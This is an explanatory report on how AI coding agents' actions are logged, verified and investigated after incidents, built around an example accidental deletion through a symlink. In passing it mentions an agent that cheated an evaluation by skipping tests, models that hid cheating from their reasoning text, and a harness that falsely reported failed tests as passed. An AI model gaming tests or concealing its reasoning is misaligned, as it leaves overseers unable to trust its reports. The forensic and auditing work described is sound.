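| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02:07 to 14:02:31 UTC |
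| Model | example-model-2026-09-14 |
| Harness | ExampleAgent 4.2.1 |
| Instruction and its author | "Clear this project's cache", typed by Dana |
| Command | `rm -r cache/*` |
| Working folder | `/home/dana/shop` |
| Permission | Standing rule, "allow deletions inside the project", set by Dana on 12 October; harness checked the path as written; no prompt shown |
| Resolved path | `/data`, reached through the link `cache` |
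| Files deleted | 9,216 |
| State before | 312 cache files and 8,904 photographs; names and fingerprints saved, no copies |
| State after | `/data` empty; link still in place |
| Error returned | None; no output |

If the log held only the instruction, the command and the error field, a reader would see that Dana asked the agent to clear the cache, the agent cleared something called `cache`, and the command succeeded. The reader would conclude that the agent had done its job and might blame Dana for keeping photographs in the wrong place.

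The resolved path, meaning the real location after the computer has followed any links, corrects that impression. The file count is further evidence, because the cache normally holds a few hundred files and the agent deleted 9,216. The record of the state before the deletion shows what Dana has lost. Dana could later use the fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each file's contents, to check that a recovered photograph is intact, but not to restore one.

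The permission field shows that the harness was partly responsible. Dana had allowed deletions inside the project. The harness checked that the path as written, `/home/dana/shop/cache`, was inside the project, but it didn't check where the link led. The harness version matters because everyone else who uses version 4.2.1 with a similar rule runs the same risk. The model version matters for a similar reason, and the developer could test whether other versions make the same mistake.

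The log also needs to identify who or what issued each instruction, because an agent can delegate work to other agents. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, found that a message labelled "user" in a subagent's transcript may come from the agent that started the subagent. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording a delegation chain, which lists each person, program or agent under whose authority the work proceeded.

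The time lets an investigator check whether another program, such as a file-syncing tool, was active on the drive at 14:02. The identifiers connect the deletion with the rest of the run. In OpenClaw's records, each tool call has an identifier that also appears on its result, so an investigator can reliably match the two. The result also includes an error flag and a time.

The rest of the run is also needed to determine whether the agent had information about the link. The ordinary folder-listing command, `ls`, prints only the name `cache`. The longer form, `ls -l`, also prints an arrow to `/data`. If that arrow appeared in the output of an earlier call, the agent overlooked or misjudged it. Otherwise, the agent failed to check. Both are cognitive errors, but a developer would look for different fixes and can tell the errors apart only from the saved results of earlier calls.

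Those results also help rule out an attack. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording the retrieved text that entered the model's input, rather than everything the agent could have looked up. If no outside text contained an instruction to empty the folder, prompt injection is an unlikely explanation.

Such a record is also awkward to share because folder names can reveal clients, illnesses or lawsuits. Careless redaction would remove the paths that explain the incident. Replacing each name with its own neutral label, used consistently, would hide these details while still showing that a link in one folder led to another.

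### Recording what happened to the files

Most of the fields in Dana's record are easy for a harness to collect. The resolved path, the file count and the state before and after are difficult, because a command-line program doesn't normally report them and recording them requires observing the files themselves.

One method is to compare the files before and after each step. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that does this. It scans at most 20,000 files per comparison, records fingerprints only for files of up to 512 MB, and stores at most 4 KB of a tool call's arguments. When a step exceeds one of these limits, it notes the gap in the record. Noting such gaps is good practice, but the limits are low for the worst accidents. The script in the September 2026 junction case deleted 55,550 files, so this recorder could at best have marked the step as too large to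 compare fully.

Git, a version control system, already records changes to code, but it covers only selected files inside a project, as Zhong and colleagues point out, and often excludes large or sensitive ones. It would have recorded nothing about Dana's photographs. The agent can also damage Git's history. In the junction case, according to Antipov, Git's index survived but the stored contents were lost, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

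Zhong and colleagues prefer to put the recorder in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Their Linux prototype, YoloFS, adds a line to a journal for every change, deletion or renaming, with a reference to what was there before. The operating system follows any links before the filesystem deletes a file, so the filesystem can record which file was actually deleted, however the command was worded. YoloFS also logs requests to open protected files and whether the user allowed or denied them.

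The same design makes many deletions reversible, because YoloFS holds back every change until the user has reviewed it. When the researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agents to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. With YoloFS, Dana could have seen the 8,904 photographs in a list of deletions before losing any of them. But YoloFS covers only files on the machine where the agent runs, so it would not have helped with the PocketOS database, which Railway deleted on its own servers.

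### What common log formats leave out

Few developers will design a log from scratch, and many will use a format that their monitoring software already accepts. The leading candidate comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records software produces about its own operation. The format's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end.

The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool. It always requires the type of operation, and it requires a class of error if the call failed. It recommends the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and the result are optional, and a developer has to turn them on.

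The default settings would record Dana's loss roughly as call 41 to the `shell` tool, lasting 24 seconds with no error. Turning on the optional fields would add the command `rm -r cache/*` and an empty result. The tool span has no standard field for the resolved path, the files changed, the permission granted or the person who granted it. The result field is meant for successful calls, so if a command deletes half a folder and then fails, the log may contain little more than the name of an error.

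OpenTelemetry's defaults are reasonable because prompts and outputs are often large and private, and many engineers who can read a company's monitoring data should never see its customers' files. For live systems that handle sensitive data, the convention recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. That would fit Ezell and colleagues' proposal to put a limited record in the report and keep the full content available for investigators.

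OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's identity better, with fields for the agent's version, the conversation and the requested model. The requested model may not show which version ran, because it can be an alias that the provider later points at a newer version. tianpan.co's *The Agent Flight Recorder*, a practitioner's guide from April 2026, therefore advises developers to log the version that the provider returns.

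The same guide recommends saving the entire input to the model, the definitions of all its tools, every setting, and the full arguments and results of every tool call. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of operations to save space, but the guide rules this out for any tool that writes, sends, pays or deletes. This advice is sound and would solve many cases in which an agent misread a document or used an outdated prompt. In Dana's case, the log would still show a harmless-looking command and an empty result, because the guide doesn't ask for the state of the files before and after the command.

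These conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, that they still had the status "Development", and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. Products have already started using them. Honeycomb, a monitoring software vendor, notes in its documentation that Claude Code can send data through OpenTelemetry and fills in the conversation, model and tool name fields.

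*K-Dense BYOK* cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent run should record. TruLens, a tool for evaluating AI applications, states in its *Semantic Conventions* that OpenTelemetry has no convention for coding agents, so it defines its own fields, such as the editor version and the workspace. If every product defines its own fields, an investigator comparing two incidents will first have to work out whether differently named fields mean the same thing.

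### What reasoning text adds

None of the fields in Dana's record shows what the agent was trying to do. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and this text is the most likely place to find an aim or a false assumption. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that cheated in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code, and its plan to do so was clear in its chain of thought. In Dana's case, an (invented) line such as "the cache only holds build output, so it is safe to empty" would suggest that the agent hadn't considered the link.

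Text that the model produced before acting is better evidence than an explanation that the agent writes afterwards, like the PocketOS "confession", because the earlier text could have influenced the action, though it may not have.

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning text reflects how it reached its answer by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning text mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises an earlier result in which reasoning models' text disclosed their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the reasoning text, which then influences the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) attributes such failures to the prompt influencing the answer directly, in which case the text may be plausible without describing the real cause.

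What an agent reads can influence its actions without appearing in its reasoning text. This is most troubling for an incident investigator when the agent may have been under attack. An agent could read a malicious instruction on a web page, delete a folder because of it, and write only about tidying up. Because the reasoning text could leave out the attack, the investigator has to look at what the model read.

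The written reasoning is sometimes reliable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but also that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise finds that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning matters. The reasoning may therefore be less reliable when an agent empties a folder, because the task is easy and the model may not need to reason in writing to do it. It is more likely to be reliable when an agent makes a long attempt to repair a broken database.

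*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets out conditions for trusting a reasoning trace as an explanation. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps, and the trace must disclose every critical cause. The trace may also have to follow standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law. Reading one trace can reveal bad logic, but it can't establish that any step caused the action.

An investigator can still learn a lot from the text by checking it against the other records. If the agent wrote that it had confirmed `cache` was an ordinary folder, the log should contain the call that checked this. If it doesn't, the statement is false, whatever caused the deletion.

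A developer could go further and experiment. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's reasoning and observes what the model does next. After an incident, the developer could restore the recorded input in a sandbox, change the line about the cache being safe to empty, and run the same model version many times. If the model deleted the files just as often, that line probably had little to do with the deletion. The results would show a tendency but could not prove what happened in Dana's run, since even a fixed random seed only makes the same output more likely. The developer would also need to have kept the complete input and the old model.

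A model's training affects how far investigators can rely on its reasoning text. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for writing about cheating led them to hide the behaviour. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in a trace therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, and developers should record this in the system documentation.

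## How can anyone tell that the record is complete and unaltered?

Dana's record explains the missing photographs only if the harness wrote it accurately and nobody has changed it since. Cryptography is fairly good at exposing later changes, but an investigator usually needs a second record, which the harness did not write, to find out whether the first was accurate.

### How a record goes wrong by accident

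A record can be wrong without anyone meaning to deceive. If a coding agent's log is on the same disk as the files the agent is changing, an agent that empties the home folder can delete the log too. A harness may also save only the beginning of a long output. If Dana's agent had listed a folder with thousands of entries, the harness could have dropped the line showing that `cache` was a link.

The main log can also have gaps when an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, because it may contain only the subagent's closing summary. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, would require the main log to include who requested each action, which agents planned and executed it, and under whose authority, all of which a summary such as "the agent decided X" leaves out.

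*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies went missing for this reason, or because a call had an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software. The rejected calls never ran, so they did no damage, but one of them could have been a near miss, such as an attempt to delete a database. The log would look complete without it. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

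Readers can also mistake the agent's own statements for evidence. Dai and colleagues had AI models from three companies read the records, quote the passages behind their conclusions, and mark which passages were supported by more than the agent's own statements. The models overestimated the share of passages with such support by 18 to 55 percentage points. Anyone who asks a model to summarise a long trace after an incident should therefore check which parts come from tool results and which from the agent's commentary.

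### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, like the fingerprints of Dana's photographs. A hash chain uses these codes to tie each record to the one before it:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)`

Here `r_i` is record number i, `H` is the hash function, `h_i` is the resulting hash, and `||` means writing one thing directly after another. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

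Real systems use functions such as SHA-256. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose instead that `H` divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder. Each record contains only the number of files that one tool call deleted, written as four digits, and the chain starts from `h_0` = 00. Record 2 is for the call that emptied Dana's second drive.

| Record | Files deleted | Number to hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
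| 1 | 0004 | 000004 | 04 |
| 2 | 9216 | 049216 | 37 |
| 3 | 0031 | 370031 | 73 |
| 4 | 0002 | 730002 | 77 |

Someone who wants to hide the loss of the photographs changes record 2 from 9216 to 0312, the number of cache files. Anyone who then checks the log will divide 040312 by 97 and get a remainder of 57. The log gives the hash as 37, so the check fails at record 2.

A more careful forger would also recalculate the later hashes. The hashes would then be 04, 57, 59 and 48, and the altered log would pass the check. Removing records from the end is even easier. Without records 3 and 4, the log contains only the hashes 04 and 37, both correct, and nothing in it shows that it was once longer.

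Both tricks fail if someone the forger doesn't control has kept the latest hash, 77, because the rewritten chain ends in 48 and the shortened one in 37.

Division by 97 is far too weak for real use. For example, changing record 2 to 0001 would leave its hash at 37, so the check would not detect the change. SHA-256, by contrast, is designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash.

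*aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for authorising agents' actions, includes a sequence number in each SHA-256 hash so that a checker can distinguish a missing record from an altered one. The design also eases the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy. The hash chain covers a digest of the sensitive content rather than the content itself, so the operator can erase the content after a set period and the chain will still pass verification. The log would still show that an action took place and whether the system allowed it, but an investigator who arrived after the erasure would not have the details.

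A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was false or missing when the log was first written. If the harness had originally written 0312 for record 2, every hash would still be correct. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and making its harness write false records. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

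### Keeping the latest hash somewhere else

Developers can keep the latest hash in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. *aiAuthZ* suggests cloud storage with a lock on stored objects. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the append-only log is part of the operator's own systems. Such a log protects well against an agent that damages its own records, but it does less to stop a company from hiding a mistake.

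Outside witnesses reduce the need to trust the log's operator. The best-known model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Each log uses a Merkle tree, which combines the records' hashes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until a single root hash is left. In a log of a million records, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular record contributed to the root. The operator can also prove that records have only been added since an earlier root. People who save the roots and compare them can catch an operator who changes old records or shows different versions of the log to different people.

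Agent traces are too private for a public log, but developers can publish hashes of them instead. A simpler option is for a timestamping service to sign each hash together with the time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) propose storing hashes on a blockchain, which could make it very hard for one company to withdraw a hash. However, a hash doesn't show whether the original record was true, wherever it is stored.

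If the harness sends a hash of the log to a witness only on the hour, someone could remove the entry for Dana's 14:02 deletion at 14:30 without contradicting any hash the witness holds. Sending a hash just before and just after each destructive action would close most of that gap. A witness can't restore a lost log from a hash, so developers should also keep a copy of the log where the agent cannot write.

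### Comparing two logs

In Event B, the hosting provider that wiped the database has its own log of the requests it received, and an investigator has to check each log for deletions missing from the other. If a deletion is only in the provider's log, either the harness missed it or someone else used the same credential. If it is only in the agent's log, the request may have failed on the way, or one of the logs may be wrong.

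Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires the agent to get permission from a separate server before sending an attachment outside the firm. The agent, the permission server and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one email, all three logs show the same recipient and attachment fingerprint. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission, so that one email is enough to show that the firm broke its policy.

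The agent's log is signed and passes its hash check, but it lists only three emails, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account.

Zhao proves that the agent's log alone could never have supported the firm's claim. Suppose the agent sent two emails with permission and a third without, and the log left out the third. That log would be identical to one from a case where the agent sent only the two permitted emails, so no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart. A single violation can disprove the claim, but supporting it takes an independent record that would have captured any violation, such as the log of a gateway that no email can bypass.

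Dai and colleagues measured how well comparing an agent's record with an independent ledger exposes alterations. They ran agents in a sandbox that logged the messages between harness and model, the processes started and the files changed, in a ledger the harness could not write to. In the strictest test, they fixed their rules before running three harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and then altered 66 of the records. Comparison with the ledger exposed 64 of the alterations. On 84 unaltered records, the check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions flagged 15 because the harness SWE-agent had left real gaps in them.

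Reading the record alone worked much worse than comparison. On an earlier set of 115 altered records, the best AI reader spotted about half of the changes, and human readers, by majority vote of three, spotted 37%. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, so comparison might do less well on longer jobs.

A ledger of messages can't reveal a false log entry if the harness gave the model the same false information. The researchers built a harness that reported failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its log. The ledger still exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred, because it also recorded the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. An exit code wouldn't help Dana, since `rm` succeeded, but the ledger's list of changed files would. So would a recorder in the filesystem like the one Zhong and colleagues built. On a home computer, no outside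 service carries out the action, so the second log has to come from a source like these.

The ledger requires a modest amount of storage. It needed 1.08 times the space of the records it checked. As the researchers stored it, it took 2.78 times, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept every version. A company that keeps both the records and the ledger would need roughly two to four times the storage of the records alone. Someone would also have to run the ledger, and it might delay the agent's work.

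The model provider may already hold a partial second log to check the record against. In the GPT-5.5 test, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. This check isn't possible under a zero-retention agreement, because the provider keeps no copies.

Few developers seem to have built a second log into their software. Dai and colleagues had an AI model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from another company also found none. For online actions, a monitored network gateway, which is an existing security measure, could fill much of the gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends sending any network access that agents require through one. This guidance is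 voluntary and mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents, but the three US agencies say it may also apply to deployers.

### Was it the agent or the user?

Two logs can agree on what happened without showing who did it. In Event C, the agent edits the volunteer's library through an employee's account, so the code-hosting service records the employee as the author. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log an agent's request the same way they log the user's own. In Zhao's example, a person could have used the agent's account to send the fourth email, so the auditor can't determine who sent it.

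The obvious remedy is to give the agent its own identity. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes short-lived identities for single tasks, which are more precise. But if the service receives only the agent's identity, it can't record which person the agent was working for.

A delegated credential can identify both the user and the agent acting for them. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes how this works with token exchange, an existing internet standard. The agent obtains a token for the user and exchanges it for a new signed token, which keeps the user's identifier in the `sub` field and adds the agent's in the `act` field. If that agent delegates to another, the next exchange adds the second agent's identifier in a further layer. The service can then log which agent acted for which user.

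Identifying an agent doesn't limit what it can do. If the PocketOS token had carried the agent's identifier, Railway would have known that an agent was calling, but the token would still have permitted the deletion. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk more directly. It recommends short-lived credentials, warns against fixed keys for agents, and says that the model must never have access to the credentials. The PocketOS agent found its token in an ordinary project file, so the company would have had to apply these rules to every key the agent could find, including those it wasn't meant to use.

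For code, the simplest label is a line in the commit message (the note attached to each saved set of changes in Git) that lists the agent as co-author. From that line, the volunteer in Event C would at least know that an agent was involved. But Git doesn't verify that line or the author's name, and anyone can leave the line out. A digital signature is stronger because it shows which key signed the commit, though if the agent signs with the employee's key, the signature identifies the employee.

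Git's history is a hash chain, since each commit's identifier is a hash that also covers the previous commit's identifier. Anyone with an up-to-date copy of the project can therefore notice if someone later removes an agent's label, but they can't tell whether the label was accurate when the agent or the user wrote it.

More identification also reduces privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan worries that services could use agents' identifiers to connect one person's activities across many sites. An agent's requests may also reveal why someone wants something. For example, a request for a flight may reveal that the traveler has a medical condition and is going to a secret job interview. A reasonable compromise would be to give services a different identifier for each task and let the deployer keep the list that links identifiers to people.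 If something went wrong, an investigator could then ask the deployer for a single entry.

### The state of standards in 2026

Most of these techniques are old, but the standards for applying them to agents are still drafts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has made the most concrete progress. One of its working groups adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and a new version replaced it in September 2026. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao points out that its minimum fields include the requested action without details such as an email's recipient. In Dana's case, a log with only these fields would show that the agent was asked to delete something, but not which folder.

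*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by identifiers that travel with each request. This is close to the two-log comparison above, but adds a record of what the user asked for. The IETF has not adopted this individual proposal, though it held a session on the subject at its recent meeting in San Francisco.

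Flanagan reports that another session at the meeting discussed whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. An investigator needs to identify both, since the software version alone isn't enough to find the trace of the run that did the damage.

NIST, the US standards institute, has moved more slowly. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to link agents' actions to a person's authorisation. NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and Booth (2026) published a blog post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October. According to Zhao, an international standard for AI system logging was also at the final-draft stage in September.

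*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes credentials that can list every step of delegation, but makes the list optional. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the systems that issue credentials, deployers manage them, and cloud platforms ensure that a stolen credential doesn't work elsewhere.

The NIST project would start with agents inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. That order makes sense because the problem is easier inside a company, but it offers little for now to the volunteer in Event C, who has to deal with somebody else's agent.

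## What do agent products record today, and who can see it?

Because the standards are still drafts, the evidence left after an incident depends on the agent product and its settings. Coding agents save a good deal by default. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal assistant, all keep a record of each session on the user's machine. GitHub says Copilot CLI's records include the prompts, the responses, the tools the agent used and details of the files it modified.

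Anthropic's terms are in *Data usage* and *API and data retention*, and OpenAI's are in *Advanced Configuration* and *Governance*. The Codex terms date from spring 2026, and both products change often.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Record on the user's machine | Full transcript, for 30 days by default | Full transcript, with an optional size limit on the history file |
| Copy at the developer | 30 days as standard; up to five years if an individual user allows training | For companies using ChatGPT accounts, logs of prompts and responses for up to 30 days |
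| Export for an employer | Session transcripts (in beta), kept for six years by default | The same 30-day logs |
| Live event feed to the employer's own systems | Available, off by default | Available, off by default |
| Undo | Restores edits made with the agent's editing tools | No production-ready command as of April 2026; users rely on Git |
| Reporting damage | `/feedback`, which sends the whole conversation | `/feedback` |

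### The transcript on the user's machine

According to Anthropic's guide to the program's folders, a Claude Code transcript contains anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text. It can also contain the system prompt, the tool definitions and the instruction files that Claude Code loaded. In Dana's case, the transcript would therefore show whether an earlier folder listing had revealed the link, but not which files the agent deleted.

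*Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex writes one file per session, with a timestamped record of every prompt, model response, tool call and approval decision. The approval records would help investigate a deletion like Dana's, which a standing rule allowed and nobody reviewed.

Both programs put these files in the user's home folder, under `~/.claude` and `~/.codex`, so an agent that empties the home folder will probably delete them too.

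A transcript that remains after an incident may be deleted later. Claude Code normally deletes the transcript of a terminal session after 30 days, but it keeps sessions from the Claude desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, until someone sets a limit. In Codex, a user can cap the size of the history file, and the program drops the oldest entries first. Users of either product can also turn off the local record.

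### The developer's copy

The developer also receives the text of each tool call, which it normally keeps for 30 days. That is long enough when the loss is obvious, as it was for Crane, who knew within minutes that his database was gone. But 30 days is too short if the owner opens the missing folder only once a year, or if an investigator hears about the case late. The AI Incident Database took four months to create its entry on the photographer's drive, three months after a 30-day log would have been deleted.

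Anthropic's longer retention periods help less with investigating accidents than their length suggests. If a subscriber allows training, Anthropic may keep the sessions for up to five years, but in a de-identified form, according to *How long do you store my data?*, which could make it hard to find the session in which a particular user lost files. When automated safety systems flag a session as violating the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. But an ordinary accident is unlikely to trigger this extension, because asking an agent to clear a cache doesn't violate the policy.

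Both companies also collect usage statistics, which contain much less. Claude Code's operational metrics leave out code and file paths. Codex's metrics record that the agent used a tool such as `shell` but not the command it ran. This protects users, but it also means neither company could use its metrics to count how often agents delete the wrong folder.

The developer has more records when the agent runs in the cloud. Claude Code on the web sends all outbound traffic through a proxy that keeps an audit log, the kind of second record an investigator needs. But the user can delete a web session at any time, which permanently removes its event data.

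### What an employer can collect

Companies have better options than individuals for viewing agent records. In August 2026, Anthropic began hosting transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions for customers on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single record per session that links prompts, responses and tool activity to a verified user. The beta service excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

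The announcement lists the content of tool calls for the web and for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. It does not mention shell commands, so a company should check whether the transcripts include them before relying on the transcripts to explain a deletion.

OpenAI keeps the equivalent logs for Codex for only 30 days and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously. The export also omits anyone who uses Codex with an API key, a credential for direct access to the model, instead of a ChatGPT account. If an agent run by one of those users caused damage, the company's export could be working correctly and still contain no record of it.

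The live event feed is the best protection against an agent that erases its own transcript, because it sends events in OpenTelemetry format to a system the agent normally can't reach. Claude Code sends log events every five seconds by default, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. At that rate, most of the record would have left the machine long before the script in the junction case finished its 103 seconds of deletions. Administrators can also lock the feed's destination so that an employee can't redirect it.

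Even after someone switches the feed on, the default settings leave out most of the content. Both products omit the text of prompts, and Claude Code also omits the arguments of tool calls, including shell commands. A company using Claude Code's defaults would see that an agent ran a shell command at 14:02, but not whether it was `ls`, which lists files, or `rm`, which deletes them. Codex's feed records whether an approval came from the user or from a setting.

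### Passwords, clients and other people's data

If Claude Code reads a file that contains a password, or a command prints one, the password goes into the transcript in plain text. Anthropic says the operating system's file permissions are the only protection for transcripts. Old transcripts are therefore another place where an agent could find a token like the one in the PocketOS case.

Anthropic suggests that users shorten the retention period, stop Claude Code from writing transcripts, or forbid it to read credential files. The third option is the one to try first, because it makes an incident less likely and doesn't destroy evidence as the other two do.

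Traces can also contain information about people who never used the agent. In Event B, an agent repairing a customer database might read thousands of names and phone numbers, and some would end up in its log. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in logs. It allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a specific purpose, and requires them to keep it secure and to delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it.

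The regulation doesn't set a number of days. Keeping restricted logs for a month to investigate accidents should be fairly easy to justify. Keeping every employee's sessions for six years, Anthropic's default for its hosted transcripts, would need a stronger argument. A company can choose a shorter period, but Anthropic's minimum is 30 days, and some laws also set a minimum time for keeping certain logs.

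Redaction solves part of the problem. After a satisfaction survey, Claude Code sometimes asks whether Anthropic may look at the session. If the user agrees, the program removes text that matches known key and token patterns from the transcript before uploading it, but sends source code and file contents unchanged. Pattern matching works for keys because they have recognisable formats, but no simple pattern can pick out a client's name or a remark about someone's illness.

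In April 2026, OpenAI released a model that can find names, bank account numbers and similar details in text, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). A developer could run a tool like this on every trace before storing it. But redaction can remove the file paths that explain an incident, so redacting only the copies that leave the company would be safer.

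### The dispute over zero retention

Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer normally keeps no copy of the session, so the transcript on the user's disk may be the only full record. The transcripts Anthropic hosts for administrators do not include local sessions covered by such an agreement.

The zero-retention agreement has exceptions. Anthropic may still keep a flagged session for up to two years. Some features also need storage to work. Code execution on Anthropic's servers, for example, can leave data there for up to 30 days. Anthropic doesn't block zero-retention customers from using these features, so an investigator should ask which ones the agent used before concluding that Anthropic has no data.

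OpenAI lists zero retention for the command-line and editor versions of Codex as a feature of ChatGPT Enterprise, while *Governance* describes up to 30 days of audit logs for Codex use through ChatGPT accounts. A customer would want to know before a session which of these applies.

In June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition of using its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the reason is that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, health care providers and law firms had trouble accepting this condition, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

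The GDPR protects personal data and allows companies to store it when they have a lawful reason, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too broad. But many of these firms had promised their clients confidentiality, so they had good grounds to object whatever the GDPR allowed.

OpenAI took the opposite position in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it using its own records and decides whether to share anything.

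Anthropic soon announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud account and sends alerts to their own staff for review. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promised a phased rollout from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use the general-access Fable models with zero retention. Willing's headline therefore overstates the change. Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 as a covered model in November, and 30-day retention remains the default.

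These systems mainly look for misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials. OpenAI also mentions agents that keep acting after being told to stop, and Anthropic mentions "autonomous misbehavior". An agent that quietly empties the wrong folder during a legitimate task might not set off either system.

If the customer holds the logs, it can investigate its own accident without waiting for the developer the way Crane waited for Railway. But the developer can no longer easily compare cases. It would have to request logs one customer at a time to find a pattern like the one behind the GPT-5.6 deletions, and some customers' lawyers would refuse.

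### What undo can and cannot restore

Claude Code takes a checkpoint before each prompt from the user and keeps snapshots for the latest 100. Anthropic warns that these cover only changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so they can't restore files that a shell command has changed or deleted. They also miss most edits by subagents. Checkpoints would not bring back the photographs that Dana's agent deleted with `rm`, and they would not have helped in the junction case, where a script did the deleting. They are therefore least useful for mass deletions and work best for small edits, which a programmer could often reverse by other means.

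*Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex had no production-ready undo command in April 2026, and that an experimental one had caused more problems than it solved. Vaughan recommends Git instead, but only for people who deliberately save their work before the agent starts.

Undo can also delete files. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file*, from February 2026, acknowledged a known bug in which rejecting or undoing a change sometimes removed the whole file. On Google's developer forum, an Antigravity user filed a *Bug Report* about a restore button that deleted files the agent had touched after the chosen point. Such bugs make investigations harder, because either the agent or the user's attempt to repair the damage could have deleted a missing file. A useful log would also record undo actions.

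Snapshots of the whole project should catch more changes than a list of the agent's edits, including changes made by shell commands. Docker Agent can save snapshots of the working folder as the agent runs, in a hidden repository separate from the project's own history. Docker says that users can review which files the agent touched on each turn and return to any earlier checkpoint. However, the feature works only inside a Git project and skips files that the project tells Git to ignore, so it may not protect large data files and private settings.

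OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has an undo feature that restores only files from steps that completed cleanly, according to its documentation. If a step crashes halfway through a deletion, undo might therefore not restore the deleted files.

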